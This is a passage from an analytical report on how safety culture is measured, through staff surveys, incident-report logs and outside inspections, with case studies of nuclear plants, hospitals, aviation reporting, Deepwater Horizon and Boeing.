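| Chemical impurities in plant systems | **−0.27** | **−0.45** |
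| Rate of events caused by human error | **−0.36** | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | **−0.31** |
| Industrial accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Six measures correlated significantly with survey scores in 2010, and seven did in 2011. Chance would produce about one in 22, so it clearly doesn't explain all of these correlations. But only scrams, findings about fixing problems, and chemical impurities had significant correlations in both years. Whether the survey works therefore depends a good deal on the measure and the year.

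Morrow and colleagues suggest that low scores may reflect growing problems that the regulator acts on only later. This would explain why the correlation with extra oversight became significant in 2011. The idea is reasonable, but the difference between −0.23 and −0.30 is too small to support it with only 63 sites. Morrow and colleagues also stress that a single survey cannot establish cause and effect. The main correlations do not account for how each plant was performing in 2010, so a plant with long-standing problems could have both a low score and poor performance in 2011.

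Some of the outcomes also partly reflect what the survey measures. Inspectors decide whether a finding reflects a wider weakness, and the regulator regards such weaknesses as related to safety culture. Employees and contractors who distrust their managers can give them low scores and also take their concerns to the regulator. Scrams, impurities and lost production depend less on opinion, so their significant correlations with the 2011 figures are the study's strongest evidence.

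Results for particular groups of questions are less stable. Sites whose staff rated their training highly had fewer scrams in 2010, with a correlation of −0.46, but the correlation was only −0.09 in 2011. Scores for a questioning attitude were more consistent, correlating with allegations at −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. Questions about personal responsibility, such as whether it is "my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", predicted very little. Nearly everyone strongly agreed with them, giving an average of 6.54 out of 7, so the answers could do little to distinguish good plants from bad ones.

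The researchers also report that all nine groups of questions together accounted for 23 to 52 per cent of the variation in ten of the eleven measures in 2010. With only 63 sites, however, nine sets of random numbers would account for about 15 per cent on average (9 divided by 62). For five of the measures in 2011, the figure was 15 per cent or less. Allegations were the exception, at 48 per cent.

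Even where a correlation holds, it does not show what score is good enough. The average plant scored 5.61 out of 7, and Morrow and colleagues point out that no established threshold separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one.

### Fire departments and self-reported injuries

Fire departments have far more injuries than nuclear plants have scrams, so researchers can study injuries with much larger samples. The Fire service Organizational Culture of Safety (FOCUS) survey asks US firefighters about managers' commitment to safety and their direct supervisor's support for it. *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes* (Geczik, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses two rounds of the survey, the first covering 22,719 people in 275 departments in 2017–2018 and the second covering 16,882 people in 170 departments in 2019–2020.

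In the first round, each extra point out of 100 for a department's management commitment was associated with 2 per cent lower odds that a firefighter there had been injured. Departments typically differed by about nine points. Since about 17 per cent of firefighters reported an injury, a department scoring ten points above another might have 14 injured firefighters per hundred instead of 17. Each extra point for supervisor support was associated with 5 per cent lower odds of injury.

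Once the researchers adjusted for age, experience, sex and rank, the second round confirmed neither result for the sample as a whole. The only remaining link was between management commitment and injuries in volunteer departments, where only 34 members had reported an injury. In the first round, career departments scored lower than volunteer ones on management commitment (68.5 against 79.9) and had about twice the rate of injuries, but paid firefighters may spend more hours on the job and answer more calls. When Geczik and colleagues took the type of department into account, the link between management commitment and injuries disappeared.

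Neither round tests whether scores predict injuries, because the survey asked people whether they had been injured in the 12 months before they answered. Their answers also depend on memory and on what each person counts as an injury. Averaging scores over a whole department makes it less likely that the link merely reflects the resentment of those who got hurt. Geczik and colleagues suggest that scores might rise and injuries fall if leaders spent more time with their crews, but a retrospective study cannot show that.

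*A descriptive analysis of the Fire service Organizational Culture of Safety (FOCUS)* (Raposa, Geczik and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey's third round, which covers 9,078 people in 89 departments. About 21 per cent had been injured in the past year, but the study concentrates on how the survey's scales correlate with one another. Management commitment to safety correlated at 0.97 with both how well leaders communicate and how inclusive the workplace is, and at −0.88 with burnout on emergency medical calls.

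Raposa and colleagues think better leadership could improve safety climate. Another possibility is that the firefighters have one general opinion of their chiefs and express it on every scale. A chief's score for commitment to safety would then differ little from a measure of popularity. It might still be associated with fewer injuries, since well-run departments may be better at many things, but it would be weak evidence about what chiefs do when safety conflicts with something else.

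### From injuries to disasters

Beus (2019) cites two kinds of evidence that safety climate matters. The first is that people have attributed disasters such as the Texas City explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill to poor climate. These judgements were made after the event, like the IAEA panel's verdict on Chernobyl. The second is the meta-analyses of injuries and lesser incidents. These events are frequent, and it is doubtful how far the findings extend to rare ones.

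Injuries and disasters often have different causes. A fall on the stairs may happen because someone didn't hold the handrail, while an explosion may result from a design fault or years of postponed repairs. A company that enforces handrail use but neglects repairs can therefore have an excellent injury record. In the nuclear study, the survey score that correlated with fewer scrams in 2010 had no correlation with that year's industrial accident rate. Morrow and colleagues concluded that the accident rate was less relevant to a plant's safety culture than the other measures. If they are right, injury data are a poor substitute for data on reactor safety.

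Even among injuries, the link may weaken as severity rises. Beus and colleagues found an uncorrected correlation of −0.24 between climate and later injuries when studies included minor ones, and −0.08 when they counted only injuries serious enough that US employers must report them. The second figure comes from two small studies, and the margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence at most. Payne and colleagues could not analyse the most serious incidents at the chemical company, such as those causing more than $150,000 of property damage, because there were too few.

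Suppose that half of all sites have a good safety climate and a 1 per cent risk of a disaster each year, and the other half have a bad climate and a 2 per cent risk. A researcher would need about 2,300 years of operation from each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. The 63 nuclear sites would take 73 years to provide that much data, even at risks far higher than anyone would accept for a reactor. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so they would take longer at the same risks.

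Survey scores also go out of date as researchers wait longer for accidents. Beus and colleagues found that the link between climate and later injuries weakened as the observation period lengthened, and the periods in those studies averaged only about nine months. A rare accident may take decades to happen, and managers and equipment change in that time, so researchers would have to repeat the survey regularly.

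This is why studies use lesser events such as scrams and small releases. These are closer to a disaster than a fall on the stairs is, but they are imperfect stand-ins. A scram can mean that something has gone wrong or that a cautious operator shut the reactor down in good time.

Even if a survey did predict disasters, most of the sites it singled out would not have one in a given year. If the average risk is 1 per cent a year and low-scoring sites have twice the risk of high-scoring ones, the risk at a low-scoring site is about 1.3 per cent, so 74 of every 75 such sites would have no disaster that year. A regulator could reasonably inspect all 75 more often, but could not justify telling any one of them that a disaster was coming, or telling a high-scoring site that it was safe.

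## Counting reported errors, near misses and concerns

Organisations that do hazardous work usually keep a log of the errors, near misses and concerns that staff report. Reports are far more common than accidents, so the log soon has enough entries to compare one unit or one year with another. But a unit may have many entries because a lot goes wrong there, or because its staff are unusually willing to report problems.

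The number of reports is the product of two things:

reports = events × chance that someone reports an event

Suppose two hospital units look like this over a year:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 50 |
| Chance that staff report an error | 20% | 80% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 |

Someone who sees only the last row would conclude that Unit A is safer, although it makes twice as many errors. If Unit A's manager cut errors and raised reporting to Unit B's levels, her count of reported errors would double, and she might have to explain why her unit seemed to be getting worse.

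The number of reports depends on how many problems occur and how likely people are to report them, and the log alone cannot separate the two. People are less likely to report a problem if they fear blame, the forms are long, they believe nobody reads them, or they receive bonuses for a low count.

### Edmondson's eight hospital units

Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher at Harvard, came across this problem by accident in a study published in 1996. She expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer drug errors, but found that they had more. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises the study.

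Edmondson's study covered eight units, picked at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so. The rate ranged from 2.3 errors per thousand patient days in one unit to 23.7 in another. Separately, Edmondson sent a questionnaire about leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 returned it.

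Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching highly had more recorded errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Recorded errors also correlated with the quality of relationships in the unit (0.74) and with how well staff thought it performed (0.76). The pattern remained after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

Edmondson argued that staff in well-led units were more willing to talk about errors, so the investigators heard about more of them. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed and interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the more punitive units tended to wear business suits, and that one nurse who had made an error said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old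 who had been bad". In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

How each error came to light also supports Edmondson. Errors that investigators knew about only because staff volunteered them correlated at 0.79 with the rating of the manager's coaching, compared with 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts. With only eight units, however, a gap that wide could be chance. Answers to the survey's most direct question, on whether the unit holds mistakes against people, correlated at 0.44 with the error rate, which is too weak to rule out chance.

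Differences in reporting may also be only part of the explanation. If all eight units had made errors at the same rate, fewer than a tenth of the errors in the unit with the lowest count would have been detected. That seems very low for a study in which investigators visited every day, so the units probably also differed in how many errors they made. The study doesn't show that the open units were safer, either. If they had made fewer errors, we would expect to find fewer in their charts, and there is no sign of this in the data. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones.

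According to Harvard Magazine, she attributed the differences to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and to particular doctors and nurse managers, rather than to the culture of the whole organisation. A hospital's total therefore combines counts from units where the same number of reports means different things.

Larger studies have not produced a simple rule. *Moderating Effects of Learning Climate on the Impact of RN Staffing* (Chang and Mark, 2011) used data from 279 nursing units in 146 randomly selected US hospitals. Learning climate correlated with the error rate but also seemed to interact with staffing levels. The relationship is described as complex in *Effects of Learning Climate and Registered Nurse Staffing on Medication Errors* (2011), a note from AHRQ, the US agency that issues the HSOPS questionnaire.

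### Psychological safety

Edmondson later studied the willingness to speak up in its own right. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines team psychological safety as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members are confident that the others will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. This differs from being close-knit, which can make a team reluctant to disagree, and from being permissive or relentlessly cheerful. In the hospital study, a nurse in one team said "You get put on trial!", while a nurse in another team at the same hospital said "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager".

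For the 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer, using seven questions about psychological safety. The intraclass correlation was 0.39, according to Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. The safety climate scales on Nordic building sites had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.19, so psychological safety seems to be more clearly a property of the team. Three of the company's publications teams had the same design and resources but averaged 3.9, 5.0 and 5.9 for psychological safety. A member of the lowest-scoring team said the leader did not want to know when things went badly.

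Teams with higher scores also did more to learn from their work, for example by asking for help and discussing errors. The scores accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in learning behaviour when team members rated it themselves, and 35 per cent when managers outside the team rated it. The lower figure is more credible because the scores and the ratings came from different people. Edmondson surveyed one company at one time, so the study cannot show whether the higher scores or the learning behaviour came first.

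A psychological safety score can help interpret a log. A short log from a team that scores 3.9 is more worrying than an equally short one from a team that scores 5.9. But the score can't be used in the formula because it isn't a percentage, and people who are afraid to report an error may be just as guarded in a survey.

### How aviation protects people who report

Aviation has tried to encourage reporting by protecting people who file reports. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976, prompted by the crash of TWA Flight 514 (Flying, *ASRS*). Pilots had reported a safety problem to their own company, but there was no mechanism for sharing it with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

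The FAA funds the system and grants the protection, but NASA receives the reports. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes the FAA's explanation that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The governing circular, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), invites pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, maintenance staff and anyone else to report actual or potential safety problems. NASA's analysts screen the reports, match those about the same event, code them and remove names. They then share the results with regulators, airlines, unions, manufacturers and researchers.

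The FAA promises not to use a report in any disciplinary action. It may still learn of a violation in some other way, such as from a radar record. In that case a pilot who has filed a report can have the penalty waived, if

- the violation was inadvertent,
- it involved no crime or accident,
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it.

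*FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a guide from the law firm Shackelford, explains that the waiver covers only the penalty, and the finding of a violation stands. The firm's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that an airman had not acted deliberately but still ruled that his conduct was not inadvertent. A pilot deciding whether to report therefore can't be certain of protection.

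Even so, the system has collected more than two million reports, according to NASA. A single report can reveal an unnoticed hazard, and a handful of similar ones can justify a warning, but reports cannot show how common a hazard is. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online guide to the programme, says people often mistake the reports for a statistically valid dataset, and advises caution with any claim based on how many there are. The waiver probably skews the counts, because a pilot who has broken a rule has a stronger reason to file than one who has only noticed a confusing runway sign.

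Outsiders cannot use NASA's database of aviation safety reports to rank airlines by safety culture, because NASA removes the names of companies as well as people. Including company names would make airlines easier to compare, but it would also give every airline a reason to discourage reports.

### English hospitals and Norwegian ambulances

England built a similar database for hospitals, and the regulator used the number of reports to help judge how safe each hospital was. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) tested whether this made sense, using 5.9 million reports from 148 trusts, the organisations that run the country's public hospitals. Acute hospitals filed about 67,000 reports between 2003 and 2005, and about 1.09 million in 2013 alone. The yearly number rose more than thirtyfold, clearly without a matching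 rise in danger to patients.

For 2011, Howell and colleagues compared each trust's reports per 100 admissions with other measures of its quality. The correlation with mortality, adjusted for how ill the patients were, was −0.01. The correlation with patients' ratings of their care was 0.09, which chance could easily produce. Howell and colleagues state in the abstract that trusts with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but in their own results the correlation was −0.15 and not statistically significant.

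A correlation near zero could mean that good hospitals have fewer incidents but report more of them, so the two effects cancel out. It could also mean that the mortality figure is a poor measure of safety. Howell and colleagues cite evidence that this figure is only weakly related to avoidable deaths.

Staff surveys from the same trusts suggest that willingness to report affects the reporting rate. The rate was higher where staff said that their trust encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26), told them about incidents (0.23) and gave feedback on changes (0.20), and lower where they said that it punished people (−0.18). It was not significantly correlated with whether staff had seen any incidents in the past month (0.09). All of these correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation. But they do not support using the number of reports to measure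 danger, and Howell and colleagues advise against using it to assess hospital safety.

*Psychometric properties of the Norwegian version of the hospital survey* (Sørskår, Abrahamsen and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of ambulance staff in Norway that used a version of HSOPS. Of the 1,154 people who answered every question, 40 per cent had filed no reports in the past 12 months and 5 per cent had filed six or more. Ten dimensions of safety climate together explained 3 per cent of the variation in the number of reports a person had filed, but between 26 and 59 per cent of the variation in four other outcomes, such as the overall safety grade that staff gave. Those four outcomes are opinions from the same questionnaire, which may inflate the figures.

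Staff who thought well of their managers, staffing levels and patient handovers had filed slightly fewer reports. Perhaps less goes wrong where they work, or they are less inclined to complain. The survey also asked how often staff report mistakes that do no harm. These answers reflect the chance that a mistake is reported more closely than the number of mistakes. The climate dimensions explained 26 per cent of the variation in them. The strongest correlation was with feedback and communication about errors, at 0.47, while the correlation with not punishing people was 0.31.

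Sørskår and colleagues consider the number of reports more useful for tracking reporting over time than for indicating risk. The count tracks reporting only while the number of events stays roughly constant.

### Better measures than the total

The ratio of minor to serious reports can show how readily staff report errors, which the total number of reports can hide. Suppose that one error in ten is serious in both Unit A and Unit B, and that staff report every serious error because it is hard to conceal. Unit A's 20 reports then consist of 10 serious and 10 minor ones, while Unit B's 40 consist of 5 serious and 35 minor ones. The serious reports correctly show that Unit A has twice as many errors. The ratio of minor to serious reports is 1 to 1 in Unit A and 7 to 1 in Unit B, which shows that Unit B's staff report a much larger share of their minor errors.

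Real ratios are harder to interpret, because the true mix of errors varies. In the English data, 70.3 per cent of incidents caused no harm and 0.9 per cent caused severe harm or death, a ratio of 78 to 1. But the person filing each report judged the severity. Pharmacies were also especially likely to report incidents without harm, so a pharmacy with a higher ratio than an intensive care unit does not necessarily have a better culture. A falling ratio could mean that staff have stopped reporting minor incidents or that more patients are being seriously harmed.

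The time taken to resolve reports is some evidence about managers, because they control it more directly than the number of errors. The calculation must include open cases. If an organisation closes eight reports in five days each and leaves two open for a year, the average for closed cases is five days, which leaves out the two it is avoiding. Managers can also close a case without fixing the problem, so an assessor should check whether it recurs.

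The share of reports that lead to a change is a more direct test of whether anyone acts on them. The English and Norwegian results both suggest that staff report more where they hear what happened after a report, although neither study shows that feedback causes the extra reports. A low share is not always bad, because many reports describe hazards that are already known. By 2017, NASA had issued about 6,350 alerts from some 1,485,000 aviation reports, or one for every 234, but an alert is only one way of using a report. It would be fairer to count distinct hazards and check how many the organisation fixed and whether the fixes worked.

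None of these measures shows how many events went unreported. To estimate that, someone has to look for events without relying on the reports. Suppose auditors read the charts in Unit A and find 30 errors, of which 6 are also among the unit's 20 reports. The estimated chance that an error is reported is 6/30, or 20 per cent, and the estimated number of errors is 20/0.2, or 100. This assumes that errors visible in the charts are as likely to be reported as other errors. If they are more likely to be reported, which seems plausible, the true number of errors is above 100.

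Checks of this kind have found that reporting systems miss most harm to patients. Howell and colleagues cite a review of case notes which found that the English system picked up only 5 per cent of errors that harmed patients, and a US government report that put the figure for adverse events among Medicare patients at 14 per cent. When the chance of a report is this low, a small change in it can hide a large change in the number of errors. If it rose from 5 to 10 per cent, a hospital could halve its errors and still file the same number of reports.

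Unreported concerns are harder to check than unreported errors, because an engineer's unspoken doubt about a launch leaves no trace of the kind a wrong dose may leave in a patient's chart. An assessor can ask engineers in confidence how many doubts they had last year and how many they raised, although the answers will depend on memory and trust. The same difficulty affects EU indicators for AI developers that cover whether staff use internal reporting channels.

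## Outside inspections and investigations, and where they contradict surveys

An outside assessor can ask follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a questionnaire or a log. If the rocket company's log shows no stopped launches, an assessor can ask engineers when they last had a doubt, whom they told and what happened next. The assessor can then sit in on the meeting where managers decide whether to launch. At several organisations, such a visit or a later accident investigation has examined the same issues as a staff survey, and the findings have sometimes been very different.

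### How assessors examine a nuclear plant

The IAEA sends assessment teams to nuclear plants that ask for one. The teams combine specialists in human behaviour with people who have run plants, and they collect evidence in five ways:

- Documents. The team reads procedures, minutes, event reports and lists of known faults, and checks how long safety repairs have been waiting.
- Interviews. Assessors put open questions to individuals, from directors to contractors.
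- Focus groups. A few people of similar rank discuss a topic without their boss, which can bring out what they all take for granted.
- Observation. Assessors attend shift handovers and planning meetings, and note what managers ask about first.
- A survey. This shows how widespread a view is.

The team analyses each kind of evidence separately and looks for themes that appear in more than one. It describes the culture before comparing it with a standard such as the IAEA's ten traits. This order partly meets Guldenmund's wish to study a culture without judging it, since readers can accept the description even if they dispute the judgement.

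Suppose a team visits the rocket company. In the survey, 80 per cent of engineers say they could stop a launch, but the log shows that nobody has. In a focus group, technicians recall a colleague who raised a doubt and spent the following year on night shifts. At the launch meeting, the manager asks for objections as he is getting ready to leave. The team should find out why most engineers are so confident that they could stop a launch, and whether they know what happened to that colleague, rather than average these findings into a score.

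The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) considers survey scores the least important part of an assessment and values surveys mainly for the conversations they start between staff and managers. INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety body, combines surveys with visits by teams that include staff on loan from other plants. It keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, which may encourage people to be frank but prevents outsiders from checking its judgements.

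### What Davis-Besse changed

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole roughly the size of an American football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from a leak had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the cooling water, which was at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

For years, staff had seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid, and air filters had clogged unusually often. The company had put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. In late 2001 it persuaded the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, to let the reactor run several weeks past the NRC's preferred inspection date. Yet the plant's official performance indicators were good, and the NRC had regarded it as a good performer.

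Until then the NRC had largely left safety culture to plant managers and concentrated on results. It kept Davis-Besse shut for two years, and when it allowed a restart in 2004, it required annual outside assessments of the plant's safety culture for five years. In 2006 it added safety culture to its routine oversight of all plants. Inspectors now consider whether a finding reflects a wider weakness, such as poor decision-making. Morrow and colleagues compared findings of this kind with survey scores.

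The NRC examines safety culture more closely if a plant's performance declines. It checks whether the company has considered safety culture as a cause, and can ask for an assessment by employees who do not run the departments concerned. At the worst-performing plants still allowed to operate, it expects an assessment by outsiders, which its own inspectors then check through interviews and focus groups.

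The NRC cannot fine a plant just for having a poor culture. Its definition of safety culture, a collective commitment to "emphasize safety over competing goals", comes from a 2011 policy statement, which is not a binding rule. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reproduces the full wording. A culture finding mostly affects how closely the regulator watches a plant and what it asks the company to examine.

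This system could have missed the problems at Davis-Besse itself. The NRC calls for the deeper assessments after performance has visibly declined, but the indicators there looked good while acid was eating through the lid. Routine inspections might have picked up the postponed work and clogged filters, if inspectors had recognised them as parts of one pattern.

### The Snorre A survey

On 28 November 2004, the Norwegian oil company Statoil lost control of a well on its Snorre A platform in the North Sea. The crew had been pulling old pipe out of the well so that the company could reuse its slot. Gas escaped through the seabed and rose around the platform, where a spark could have ignited it. Most of the people on board left by helicopter. Those who stayed stopped the flow by pumping heavy drilling mud into the well, and nobody died. According to a thesis summarised in the Norwegian research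 database Sikt, only small margins prevented a major accident.

A year before the Snorre A gas blowout, staff on the platform took part in a safety culture survey. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen (2009) compared its results with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. The survey results were favourable, but the Norwegian petroleum regulator found that people had departed from company procedures, assessed risks poorly and broken the rules on well barriers, the layers of steel, cement and mud that keep gas in. It also found that managers had been too little involved. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) trace the event to a business culture intent on optimising performance, including in safety-critical work.

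The survey recorded workers' general impressions. A worker asked whether people follow procedures may think of helmets and work permits, and truthfully answer yes. The investigators instead followed a single job from the first plan to the blowout and compared each step with the rules. Engineers and managers did much of the planning, so a platform worker might never have seen that it was deficient. Antonsen concluded that a survey alone has little value for predicting accidents.

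The stronger evidence for that conclusion is that investigators found widespread poor practice of a kind the survey was supposed to reveal. A good score followed by a blowout would not be enough, since even a safe platform can be unlucky. Still, this is one platform, and Antonsen could make the comparison only because something went wrong there. Statoil also took over running Snorre A only in 2003, so working conditions may have changed after staff answered the survey.

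### The Deepwater Horizon survey

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Its owner, Transocean, was drilling the Macondo well for BP. After four fatal incidents, Transocean had commissioned Lloyd's Register, an inspection and certification company, to review its safety culture. Lloyd's Register told Energy Voice that it was commissioned in November 2009.

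According to the law firm Parker Waichman's summary of New York Times reporting, two Lloyd's inspectors visited the rig from 12 to 16 March, five weeks before the explosion, and questioned at least 40 Transocean workers in focus groups and individual interviews. The review therefore went well beyond a questionnaire. Its summary, quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, described the rig's safety culture as "robust, largely fair, and inclusive". Almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns, and expected action if the problem could be fixed on the rig.

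The same review also found that workers felt they had little influence over Transocean's divisional and corporate management. They said they often saw unsafe behaviour and thought drilling took precedence over planned maintenance, according to New York Times reporting quoted in *Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (Harper's, 2010). That report says many workers feared reprisals for reporting mistakes, which seems to contradict the confidence described in the summary. Perhaps they trusted the managers on the rig but not those ashore. *Fear Kills* (Government Executive, 2010) cited the survey as an example of a culture that discourages honest dialogue, while the board cited it as a positive assessment that preceded a disaster.

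The review missed how the crew and the companies were managing the risk of a blowout. The board gives several reasons:

- The crew judged safety on the rig by injuries that cost working time. These say little about process safety.
- The crew believed that Transocean's procedure for thinking through the risks of a job was sound and helped them to work safely. The board found that the company had not properly put its planning and risk management processes into practice at Macondo.
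- The review did not reach the deepest level of Schein's model, the assumptions that people take for granted.

The survey also questioned only Transocean's workers, although BP shared control of the job. Both companies changed the steps for temporarily closing the well without first assessing the hazards. Even if a driller and his supervisor trusted each other completely, their answers could not have shown whether BP's engineers ashore had thought a change through.

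So adding interviews to a survey is not enough. Forty people who share a mistaken belief about a procedure will repeat that belief in a focus group too. To find the mistake, an assessor would have had to check whether the crew on a recent job had followed the procedure and whether it covered the main hazards.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive had taken a harsher view of the company after inspecting four Transocean rigs in the North Sea in 2009. In a leaked report, it praised the company's training and communication about incidents but described a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance" (SHP, *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs*). Time (2010) says that the warning came two months before the explosion. The British inspectors and the American crew both pointed to problems above the level of a single rig, which a survey of one rig is poorly suited to measure. The North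 Sea rigs may still have been worse places to speak up than the Deepwater Horizon.

### The expert panel on Boeing

After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US Congress ordered an outside review of aircraft makers that do part of the FAA's work. More than 1,000 Boeing employees inspect aircraft, approve designs or carry out related tasks on the regulator's behalf. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to act independently of the company in this work.

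The 2020 law asked whether the company's processes foster a safety culture, whether its efforts to put safety above all other priorities work, and whether it can make reasonable decisions on the FAA's behalf. The panel included specialists from NASA and the FAA. It began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* describes its evidence:

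- more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, including over 100 policies and procedures
- seven surveys by Boeing and two of its trade unions
- more than 250 interviews, each lasting at least an hour, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees ranging from line workers to a board member

The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It reported a "disconnect" over safety culture between senior managers and the rest of the company. Boeing's written safety management procedures matched international standards, but many employees did not know about the company's safety culture programme or understand its purpose. Boeing divides a positive safety culture into five components. It had put most effort into two of them, reporting problems and treating people fairly when they make mistakes, but most of the employees interviewed understood even those two poorly.

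Not knowing a company's vocabulary is fairly weak evidence of danger, since an inspector who has never heard the phrase "just culture" may still refuse to approve a faulty aircraft. The panel's findings about how Boeing handled employees' concerns are more serious. Boeing had run a confidential reporting system called Speak Up since 2019, but employees doubted that it protected their anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not confirm that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns managers heard. A manager who decided on pay and promotions could also end up investigating a report from their own staff.

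The employees working on the FAA's behalf had better protection than before, because Boeing had separated their organisation from the design engineers. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some of these employees said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for.

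The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its measures to protect these employees worked, and received none. For the company's safety training, Boeing counted how many people had finished a course but not what they had learned. In August 2023, while the panel was at work, Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". The panel did not find objective evidence of a commitment that matched the company's own description. (It also noted how little product safety counted in executives' bonuses.)

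The review has weaknesses too. Its interview team developed the criteria for judging answers after the interviews, which leaves more room for assessors to find what they expect. The panel usually wrote that "many" or "some" employees held a view, without giving numbers. It also complained that Boeing's people asked it few questions, and took this as a sign that the company encouraged speaking more than listening. But some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more careful.

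### What regulators have reported about Boeing since

In January 2024, shortly before the review panel reported, the cover over an unused doorway came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft with four bolts missing. The FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month until October 2025. It also accepted all 53 of the review panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

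A later enforcement case supports one of the panel's main concerns. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) reports that Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine in January 2026 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA had found hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing's Renton factory and at the Wichita plant that built its fuselages. It also found that a Boeing employee had pressed a staff member acting for the FAA to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, even though the staff member had already concluded that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

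This happened while the panel was working, and it is the kind of interference the panel said was still possible. The case shows that at least one inspector was willing to reach an unwelcome verdict, but not how often such interference happened. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led a Senate inquiry into the Alaska Airlines incident, said Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of business. The FAA replied that it had imposed the legal maximum.

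In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue the final certificates that declare new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft safe to fly in alternate weeks, while the FAA issued them in the other weeks. Over eight months, Boeing's and the FAA's inspections produced comparable findings on production quality, so in July 2026 the FAA returned the task to Boeing for all new aircraft of both types (FAA, 2026).

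One advantage of this comparison is that it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the culture. If Boeing's inspectors had been giving in to pressure, they would probably have found fewer faults than the FAA's inspectors found in similar aircraft. But both sides knew that the FAA was comparing them and that Boeing stood to regain its authority. The comparison also covers the finished aircraft, not whether a mechanic on the production line feels safe reporting a missing bolt. The FAA says it will continue to assess Boeing's safety culture, but its announcement gives no results from that assessment. The Transportation Department's inspector general is also examining how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

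### Whether hindsight makes every culture look bad

Accident investigators know the outcome before they start, which can make it seem more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had turned out. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as though they did not know it. Engineers at a rocket company might record 30 doubts before every launch. If the twentieth launch explodes, investigators will find the one doubt that was right, and ignoring it will look reckless. They may never look at the 599 other doubts, or at how sensible it seemed to dismiss them.

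Transocean made a version of this argument after the US Coast Guard described its culture as "running it until it breaks". The company replied that the Coast Guard had inspected the rig seven months before the accident and certified it as fully compliant, according to a press report reposted by ProgramBusiness. Blaming culture can also end an investigation too soon. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum regulation, warns that investigators who attribute a decision to poor culture may not ask what else caused it. Companies may then try to enforce the rules more strictly, including rules that do not work.

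The objection is a good reason to distrust a general verdict such as "poor culture" when it comes after an accident. It applies much less to particular facts. The Coast Guard also found that Transocean had allowed gas alarms and shutdown systems to be bypassed, which is a matter of fact rather than judgement. Evidence from before the accident is better still, because the people who gave it did not know an accident would follow. While the Deepwater Horizon was still drilling, the British inspectors had written about blame and workers on the rig had talked about neglected maintenance.

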